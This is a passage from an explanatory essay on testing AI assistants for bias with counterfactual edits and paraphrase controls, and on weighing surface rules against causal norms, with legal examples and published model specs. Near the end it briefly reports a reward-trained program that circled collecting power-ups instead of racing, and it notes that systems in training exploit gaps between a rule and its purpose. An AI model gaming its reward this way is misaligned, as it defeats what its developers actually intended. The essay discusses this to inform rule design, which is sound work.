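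Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found models more sensitive than human experts to a patient's gender and style of writing. Its questions are whether each of 100 patients should manage at home, see a clinician or receive resources such as lab tests. The edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, make the text sound uncertain or add colourful language. Yang and colleagues used two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change, which gave 120 statistical tests against matched paraphrases. Only 5 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

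The control edit needs to change about as much text as the edit being tested, because the amount of editing can itself change a model's answers. On the question about managing at home, the smaller model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens and 14% when it altered 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite would therefore make the swap look harmless. Comparing a colourful rewrite with one extra sentence exaggerates the effect of style, and in the reanalysis many more style effects reached significance against that weaker control.

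For the gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases were within half a percentage point of the target. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 of 196 came that close, and the rest changed too little. Controls that change too little can make an edit's effect look larger than it is, so the failures to find an effect are more convincing, but the effect of colourful language may be slightly exaggerated.

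Testing whether an edit changes a model's answers requires controlling for more than random sampling. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than chance did, as measured by asking the same question repeatedly. But 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect when the edit was compared with the paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, so the paraphrases may not explain the whole reduction.

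The method can detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. Adding a year to their age had almost no effect.

However, paraphrases are imperfect controls because they can change the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged 81.8% of model rewrites consistent in meaning with the original, though they often disagreed with one another. Some of those rewrites were meant to sound more convincing or more cautious, so plain paraphrases may preserve meaning more often. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that models rewriting patients' accounts sometimes invented details, at rates from 5% to 39% depending on the model. A control that changes the meaning produces larger changes in the answers, which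 makes a real effect of gender harder to detect.

Even when the edit and the paraphrase have equal effects, a patient whose diagnosis changes with her gender has reason to complain. But if her diagnosis would change just as readily with the word order, training the model to ignore gender won't solve her problem.

### Measuring probabilities and direction

Counting changed answers misses any effect too small to change an answer. Suppose an edit lowers a model's probability of saying "yes" from 95% to 85%. The model will still usually say "yes", so the count may stay at zero. Jensen-Shannon divergence, one of the measures Yang and colleagues recommend, averages the two probability distributions and calculates how far each lies from that average. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is about 0.02 here.

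Measures based on probabilities matter most when a model nearly always gives the same answer. On the original MedPerturb cases, the smaller Llama model said "yes" to the question about resources 99% of the time. Simulations based on those answers showed that two of the measures calculated from yes-or-no answers could not detect an effect of any size, while the probability-based measures still worked.

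Two Qwen3 models showed a clear gender effect when deciding whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in 4,472 biographies. Making the person female reduced the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would lower the probability from 50% to 38% if the model were undecided. But the models were usually so certain that the shift hardly ever changed the answer, and the swap changed less than one percentage point more answers than paraphrasing did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the effect on the 8-billion-parameter model was still significant when measured by probabilities, but no longer when measured by the number of changed answers.

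They found the size and direction of this effect with a regression that included whether each swap made the person female or male. Most of their other tests compare only how much the outputs change, which can hide a consistent bias. Suppose mentioning pensioners lowers every reply's friendliness score by one point, while a paraphrase lowers half of the scores by one point and raises the other half by one point. The changes are equally large, but only mentioning pensioners makes replies less friendly on average.

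This makes one of the paper's null results less reassuring. Yang and colleagues also re-examined DiscrimEval, in which a model makes decisions about people who differ in age, race or gender from a white 60-year-old man. None of the 14 differences had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. Yet describing the person as Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of saying "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. A test of direction might have found a difference that the tests of size missed.

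The probability-based measures don't suit long replies, and they need the model's next-token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. The percentages may not apply to current assistants, because the models tested were fairly small or old and the larger ones were generally steadier.

### Rewriting a text twice

A model that rewrites a text often tidies it as well. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure which features of a reply raise a reward model's score. They used GPT-4o to rewrite replies, but it nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change, and these corrections distorted the results.

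One solution is to rewrite the text twice, first changing the feature and then changing it back. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than using the original, means that both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriting model.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should not affect it. One review began "It wsa great to see" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with "It", the typos remained corrected and the score was still −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the error from rewriting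 once grew as they added more typos, while the estimate from rewriting twice stayed near zero.

They prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The accidental changes must follow the same distribution whichever way the model changes the feature. The reward must be the sum of one part that depends on the accidental changes and another that depends on everything else. The accidental part then has the same average in both rewrites, so it cancels on average when we subtract one score from the other.

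The first condition can fail if errors build up across rewrites. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that texts sounded more certain after five successive rewrites than after one. Suppose the second rewrite adds *d* points to the reward through such drift. For texts that originally had the feature, the twice-rewritten version is the one with the feature, so the estimate is *d* too high. For the other texts, it is the version without the feature, so the estimate is *d* too low. If half the texts had the feature, the errors cancel in the overall average but remain in the average for each half.

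On real reward models, the method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short replies. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long replies may come mainly from such comparisons. That conclusion depends heavily on the first condition, and lengthening a reply may well cause different accidental changes than shortening one.

### A test plan for the rule about pensioners

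The developer can start with 100 ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet, and write each in four versions. The user is a nurse or a pensioner, and is either polite or calls the assistant a useless machine. In the log, mentions and abuse tended to occur together, but here every combination is equally common. She repeats the test with other wordings, such as "I'm a plumber" and "I've retired", and collects perhaps ten replies to each version. The figures below are the shares of negative replies she would expect from the three assistants in the earlier example with 1,000 messages.

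| Assistant | Polite nurse | Polite pensioner | Abusive nurse | Abusive pensioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Biased | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Retrained never to object to a message with a mention | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Under the first reading of the rule, any negative reply to a pensioner is a violation, so the even-handed and biased assistants fail and the retrained one passes.

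The test can't show whether an assistant satisfies the second reading, which concerns the rates in actual use. The developer made half of each group's test messages abusive, so the even-handed assistant objects to half of the nurses' messages and half of the pensioners', but its rates in the log were unequal. To judge the second reading, the developer has to count replies in the log or weight the test results to match the log.

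For the third reading, she compares nurses and pensioners who are equally polite or equally abusive. The even-handed assistant passes and the biased one fails. If the norm requires the mention to make no difference, the retrained assistant also fails, because it gives an abusive pensioner a friendlier reply than an abusive nurse. She should examine the polite and abusive pairs separately, since opposite effects could cancel each other out.

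Each pair also needs a paraphrase control that changes as many words as the edit. In the nurse's polite message, the tester could replace "fix" with "repair". If this produces as many negative replies as replacing "nurse" with "pensioner", the result is evidence of general instability rather than of bias against pensioners. She should compare the direction of the changes as well as their size. She also has to allow for the number of comparisons, because with 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, an unbiased assistant would have a 46% chance of failing at least one. Dividing the threshold by 12, as Yang and colleagues do, reduces that chance to about 5%.

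Requests such as the August walk need separate treatment because a mention of pensioners may justify a warning. She can state in both versions that all the walkers are over seventy, and vary only whether the message calls them pensioners or choir members. Both versions then call for about the same caution, so a harsher tone towards the pensioners counts against a norm that forbids the direct effect. If she leaves out the walkers' age, extra warnings count against the third reading but not against a norm that permits them. She should also include some requests that call for no caution, since the direct effect may differ there.

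Names and dialect need separate edits, because changing all three features at once wouldn't show which one mattered. She can leave out any mention of age and sign the message "Mildred" or "Chloe", using several names for each age group since a name may also signal class. In another set, she rewrites the messages in the regional dialect. Curt replies to the dialect don't violate the third reading, but they do violate a norm that protects older users from getting worse replies because of their dialect.

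A dialect rewrite changes many words, so a matched paraphrase will be hard to produce. She could borrow the idea of rewriting twice and compare a message rewritten into the dialect with the same message rewritten into the dialect and back. The comparison is still imperfect, since a model may make different mistakes when writing the dialect than when removing it.

The developer can replace single words herself, but a model will probably have to write the longer edits, and somebody has to check them. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model can mark an edit as impossible, and a separate model judges each rewrite. Automatic checks also reject some rewrites, such as those less than 0.75 or more than 1.30 times as long as the original. Even accepted edits can be wrong. In an audit for *UNMASK* (2026), a human reviewer found that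 98 of 100 accepted edits had removed the intended feature correctly, but only 94 had preserved the label as intended. An error rate of 6% could hide or mimic an effect of one or two percentage points, so the developer should read a sample of her own edits.

### What the results can't decide

These tests measure how much a mention of pensioners changes the assistant's responses, but not whether the change is appropriate. The figures for heat warnings would be the same whether the warnings were sensible or patronizing.

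Yang and colleagues say that their method does not judge whether a model should rely on an attribute. In the medical studies, people made that judgement before the tests began and removed questions about conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, where a doctor would be wrong to ignore the patient's sex.

Rauba and colleagues likewise require the tester to say in advance which edits should change the answer. In their example, a patient's name should not affect advice about heart disease, but a change in cholesterol that puts the patient in a different risk category should. A developer who tests only name changes will give a perfect score to an assistant that recommends the same treatment to everyone.

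## When a rule over surface features is still the better choice

Under the test plan for the rule about pensioners, the developer needs 4,000 replies to test a single wording (100 requests in four versions, with ten replies to each). She can check one reply against "never respond negatively to a message that mentions pensioners" by reading only the message and the reply. If she maintains several hundred rules, she may reasonably prefer ones she can check by reading, even if they sometimes give the wrong verdict.

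### "Speed Limit 55" and "drive safely"

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* repeats an example from Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*. A legislature that wants safe roads can post "Speed Limit 55" or tell people to "drive safely". Some people drive safely at 60 miles per hour and others dangerously at 50, so the speed limit doesn't fit its purpose very well. But drivers can follow it much more easily than "drive safely", and the police can enforce it more consistently.

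Schauer himself thinks that people often overstate the value of certainty and predictability. In his 1991 article he relies more on an argument about mistakes, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Any general rule gives the wrong result in some cases.
2. People who may set a rule aside whenever it seems wrong also get some cases wrong, because they misjudge them.
3. The better arrangement is the one whose mistakes do less harm in total.
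4. For some decisions and some decision-makers, that arrangement is to follow the rule.

In those settings, people should follow the rule even where it gives the wrong result.

Critics of a rule usually point to a case it gets wrong, such as a safe driver who is fined for speeding, but this shows only that the rule sometimes gives the wrong result. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" would also fine some safe drivers and let some dangerous ones go. If the speed limit leads to six mistakes in a thousand cases and her judgement leads to ten, the speed limit is better. Schauer compares someone who rejects the limit after seeing one of its mistakes to a gambler who sees a double six on the first throw and concludes that twelve is more likely than seven.

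The third premise is about harm, so counting mistakes isn't enough. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests to plan summer walks, 50 of them from people for whom the heat would be dangerous. The developer could tell it to warn anyone who is at risk. Or she could use a surface rule and have it mention the heat whenever the walk lasts more than an hour and the forecast is above 28 degrees. The results might look like this:

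| Instruction | Missed warnings | Needless warnings | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rule | 2 | 352 | 354 |
| Warn anyone at risk | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The surface rule leads to more than ten times as many mistakes, but it is still the better choice if a missed warning is worse than about 42 needless ones. That seems likely, since a missed warning can end in heatstroke and a needless one gives the reader an extra sentence to read.

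The fourth premise is empirical, and Schauer thinks that whether it holds depends on the institution, the country and the period. A developer can test it more easily than a legislature can, because she can give the assistant the same messages under both instructions and compare the mistakes. But she needs to know the right answers to do this, and people may disagree about them.

One objection is that a sensible decision-maker could judge each case on its merits, count the value of having a rule as one of the reasons, and depart from the rule only when that was worth it. Schauer replies that someone who misjudges cases may also underestimate how often she does so. He imagines a police officer who wants to tap a suspect's phone without a court order. She is convinced that the suspect is dangerous and that nobody will abuse the power, and she may be right. Many people would still not want officers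 to make that decision. Even if the officer ought to do what she thinks best, the people who design the system may be right to stop her.

The phone tap also raises the question of who should have the power to decide, which doesn't depend on who makes fewer mistakes. The US Constitution sets the minimum age for senators at thirty. Even if Congress decided that thirty-five would now serve the original purpose better, it couldn't apply the higher age, because it can't change the Constitution on its own. Similarly, a company may want its staff to decide when an assistant can report a user to the police, however good the assistant's judgement is.

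Schauer also describes a compromise in which officials follow a rule unless they have a very strong reason not to. They don't look for such reasons, but they act on obvious ones. An assistant that treated the rule about pensioners this way could still object to "You useless machine", since the abuse is obvious. To discourage careless exceptions, Schauer suggests punishing people severely if breaking a rule turns out to be a mistake, and not at all if it turns out well. A developer could score an assistant's departures from a rule the same way during training.

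### When the proxy stops working

A speed limit is useful only as long as speed is related to danger. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* collects laws in which a similar link broke, often soon after legislators or diplomats had relied on it.

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place objects carrying nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down on their target before completing a full circle. An object is not in orbit until it has gone round once, so the missiles complied with the treaty. They could also strike from space without alerting the American early warning system. The United States eventually improved its warning system, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named such missiles.

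A proxy can also fail without anyone trying to evade it. In 1991, US export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept improving, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised the threshold to 85,000 million. By then, buyers could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. But the controls remained in force until 2006.

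The meaning of the word "pensioner" could change too. If players of an online game started calling slow opponents pensioners, many messages containing the word would have nothing to do with older people, and a rule about the word would mostly protect gamers.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* accepts that legislators can have good reason to use proxies. It considers "no vehicles in the park" a better rule than a ban on unreasonably annoying or endangering visitors, partly because it leaves less room for misjudgement. It recommends writing the purpose into the law, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still serves it, and updating the rule quickly. US agencies often find it difficult to update rules quickly because they normally have to consult the public and then wait 30 days before a new regulation takes effect. A developer can change an assistant's instructions in an afternoon,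 although habits from training take longer to change. Outdated proxies are therefore a less serious objection to a developer's rules than to a treaty, provided that the developer reviews them.

### What causal constraints cost in an admissions model

A developer could avoid both crude proxies and loose judgement by writing the causal norm as a mathematical constraint that every decision must satisfy. However, *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves that many such constraints have drawbacks.

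They imagine a college with a limited number of places. An applicant's race affects her educational opportunities, which affect both how well prepared she is and her score on an admissions test. The college sees only race and test score. The people with a stake in its decisions all want to admit students who will graduate. Some of them also want more students from an underrepresented group, and they may disagree about how much this matters. For each of them, the value of admitting an applicant is

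chance of graduating if admitted + λ (if the applicant belongs to the group),

where λ is zero or more and differs from person to person.

A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of these people would prefer another policy that the college could adopt without adding places. According to the theorem, in almost every policy problem of this kind, a college that accepts a common causal constraint ends up with a dominated policy. Such constraints include path-specific fairness, which forbids an attribute's influence along chosen paths, and counterfactual equalized odds, which requires that applicants who would do equally well if admitted have the same chance of admission whatever their group. In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the college could have had more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group by dropping the constraint.

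The proof starts from the undominated policies, which all set a cutoff for each group and admit the applicants whose expected value is above it. Under counterfactual equalized odds, the cutoff for one group determines the cutoff for the other, and the number of places then determines both. At most one undominated policy can therefore satisfy the constraint, and almost any small change in the population would make that policy violate it too.

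In the admissions model, counterfactual fairness forbids race to influence the decision along any path, and only a lottery satisfies it. Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have chance *p*. If they had belonged to the other group, they would have had different schooling and a range of different scores, and the constraint requires their average chance of admission in that case to be *p* as well. Since nobody's chance is higher than *p*, the average can equal *p* only if everyone in the other group has exactly that chance. The same comparison in reverse gives *p* to everyone in the first group. If the college has places for half of its applicants, it has to toss a coin for each of them and ignore their scores.

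This argument assumes that an applicant with any given score could have had any other score if her race had been different. If race shifted every score by ten points, the college could satisfy the constraint with cutoffs ten points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare. The college could also use something that race doesn't affect, such as age in one version of their example, but it would then have to admit people by age alone.

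The general theorem assumes that everyone agrees on which applicants within a group are preferable, and that applicants' values are spread out smoothly rather than bunched at a few levels. "Almost every" means that a population drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have probability zero of being an exception. Exact exceptions can still exist for a reason, as with the cancellations in the two lenders' files. The theorem doesn't always apply to one less demanding constraint, which concerns only how many rejected applicants would have graduated, but it does apply in some common cases, including this admissions model.

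Scarcity also matters. If the college had room for everyone, it could admit them all, satisfy counterfactual fairness and lose nothing by its own standards. An assistant's friendly replies aren't scarce like college places, because it can be friendly to one user without being rude to another.

### Is a norm worth keeping at a cost?

The theorem is not a defence of surface rules. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, an observational criterion. They recommend choosing policies by their expected outcomes, which also requires causal knowledge because the college has to estimate who would graduate if admitted.

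The theorem also doesn't condemn every norm about causes. Suppose the college forbids only the direct effect of race, so it has to use the same cutoff score for everyone. At that score, 65% of the majority and 60% of the underrepresented group would graduate. Someone who considers membership of the group to be worth five percentage points would choose exactly this policy, so it is not dominated. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that an applicant's value under each race can vary separately. With a single score that stays the same when only the race on the form changes, the two values are tied together. (If the percentages were the other way round, the college could gain both graduates and diversity by lowering the cutoff for the underrepresented group, and the common cutoff would be dominated after all.)

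When following a norm does lead to worse outcomes, a defender can reply that the norm is worth following anyway. The model assumes that nobody values the norm itself, so the theorem leaves out the preferences of someone who thinks it wrong to let race influence a decision, whatever the results. Schauer makes the related point that rules can serve aims people hold for reasons other than consequences. For example, someone who considers nearly all torture wrong in itself might support a complete ban because it would prevent more of the torture she objects to.

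Whether this reply works depends on why the college adopted the norm. If it adopted counterfactual fairness to help a disadvantaged group, the reply fails, because a different policy could give the group more places and the college more graduates. If the college believes it owes each applicant a decision unaffected by race, it can consistently accept the loss. But it would then have to defend a lottery to applicants who had worked hard for their scores. Many people who like the norm in the abstract would probably abandon it at that point, perhaps because they wanted to forbid only some of the causal paths from race to the decision.

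Assistants often lose much less accuracy or usefulness by following their norms. An assistant can mark a proof just as accurately if it ignores the student's name, and removing the sneer about pensioners doesn't make any reply less useful. Forbidding the heat warning as well would make some replies less useful, since some people need it.

### Stating the purpose and trusting the assistant's judgement

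Instead of a surface rule or a constraint, the developer could write, "We don't want older people to get worse help because of their age", and leave the assistant to work out what that requires. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this with the work of judges, who also have to apply general language to cases that nobody foresaw. It quotes Hart on the two handicaps of anyone who regulates the future, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". A stated purpose helps with the first, because the assistant can apply it to a message about a state pension even if the developer never thought of that wording. It helps less with the second, because if the developer hasn't decided whether older users should get extra warnings, the assistant has to decide for her.

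Laws that state only a broad principle can work. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* mentions the Sherman Act, which simply makes contracts in restraint of trade illegal. But American courts have been working out what that means since 1890, and they publish their reasons. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that the usual training data for assistants contain no such record. A label shows which of two replies an annotator preferred, but not which principle prevailed when two principles conflicted. Razeghi cites Buyl and colleagues, who found that in a large portion of such data the stated principles either conflict or favour neither reply.

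Recent studies suggest that models often disagree about what a written principle requires. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. They asked five open-weight models whether replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. The figure was over 85% for two rules, one of which required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

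The first result is less dramatic than it sounds, because a single dissenter was enough to count as disagreement. If five judges each departed from a shared view 13% of the time, independently of one another, they would fail to be unanimous in half of all cases. The 85% figure is more worrying, because it is close to the 94% disagreement that five judges would produce by tossing coins. The rule may be part of the cause, since it is hard to say whether a soup recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit, and the models may have differed over whether the rule applied at all.

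He and colleagues reduced the disagreement by telling the models how to read a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They tried twelve such instructions on the five most disputed rules. The models disagreed most, or nearly so, when given no instruction, though only a few of the instructions helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Rewriting rules to remove ambiguities also made judgements more consistent. But agreement doesn't make a verdict right. If all five models read the rule about pensioners by its wording, they would agree that the curt reply to the insult about the spreadsheet violated it.

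More capable models and a much more detailed document don't remove the problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them to judge replies from OpenAI's models. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and the three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the document. All the requests forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

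The same study found that all five OpenAI models failed the compliance check in 9.7% of the requests on which their replies differed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they differed least. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found principles that contradicted each other or allowed several readings. Comparing models' replies could be an easy way for a developer to find out which instructions need a firmer rule.

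Neither study compared surface rules with statements of purpose, so neither shows how much consistency a surface rule would add. The models they tested are also more than a year old. But even a judge who read every rule perfectly couldn't tell from a single transcript whether the mention had made a reply negative.

### How the published rulebooks divide the work

Anthropic relies mainly on Claude's judgement. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom an employer trusts to work without a rigid checklist, and they want it to find the best action in situations that rules don't anticipate. But Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", so the company keeps some "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour that Claude should never engage in.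 It explains the reasons for these too, in line with its research on training models on reasons.

Guidance can fall between clear-cut rules and broad principles. The legal scholar Yuval Shany and his co-authors, in a commentary excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, note that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that it also defines terms, ranks priorities, gives examples and separates strong duties from weak ones.

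*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) counts 405 separate instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec. Some are hard boundaries, some are defaults for when nobody has stated a preference, and some are rubrics for deciding grey areas. Each section has one of five levels of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones.

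This ranking can't settle conflicts within a level. Xie and colleagues confirmed five such conflicts among 405 rules. In one, a user asks the assistant to add comments to a piece of code and return only the code, which happens to contain a syntax error. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, and another requires code that runs. Five conflicts isn't many, though the search may have missed some. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly with the number of rules, and 405 rules already make more than 80,000 pairs.

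How strict a rule is doesn't depend on whether it covers surface features or causes. "The student's name must never affect the mark" is about causes and allows no exceptions. "Recommend professional help when a user is upset" mentions only what the assistant can see, but a developer can still let the assistant depart from it for a good reason. So a company that wants a firm rule on some subject still has to choose between a rule about surface features and a norm about what may influence the result.

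### Choosing between a surface rule and a causal norm

Whether a rule over surface features is the better choice depends first on how much harm its mistakes do. The rule about heat warnings is attractive because it makes many trivial mistakes but prevents a few serious ones. The rule "Never respond negatively to a message that mentions pensioners" lacks this advantage because it could stop the assistant from correcting a dangerous misunderstanding.

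The choice also depends on who can check the causes. A developer who can edit messages and rerun the assistant can test a causal norm, so they have less need of a substitute. A customer with one transcript or an auditor with only a log can't, so a rule whose violations they can see may serve them better. Sometimes following a surface rule guarantees that the causal norm is met. If a program removes students' names before the assistant marks their proofs, the names can't affect the marks, and anyone can confirm the removal by searching the assistant's inputs. The developer would still have to deal with other clues to a student's identity, such as dialect.

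The proxy also has to remain reliable between reviews. The length of a walk and the temperature will probably be as relevant to heatstroke in ten years as they are now. Slang changes faster, and so did the computing power in the export controls. Where a proxy is likely to become less reliable, a developer who uses a surface rule should record its purpose and decide when to check it again. If she can't update the rule, perhaps because it's in a product she no longer controls, a statement of purpose may stay useful longer than a surface rule.

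Finally, a gap between a rule and its purpose is more dangerous if someone gains from it. The Soviet Union had a military reason to study the words "in orbit". A system in training can find such gaps without anyone intending it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to try to win. The program instead drove in circles, repeatedly collecting the same power-ups and crashing into other boats. A developer who rewards an assistant for following a surface rule should expect it to find the easiest way to comply, and users may exploit the rule too. The rule about heat is safer because hardly anyone would lie about the length of a walk to get a weather warning.
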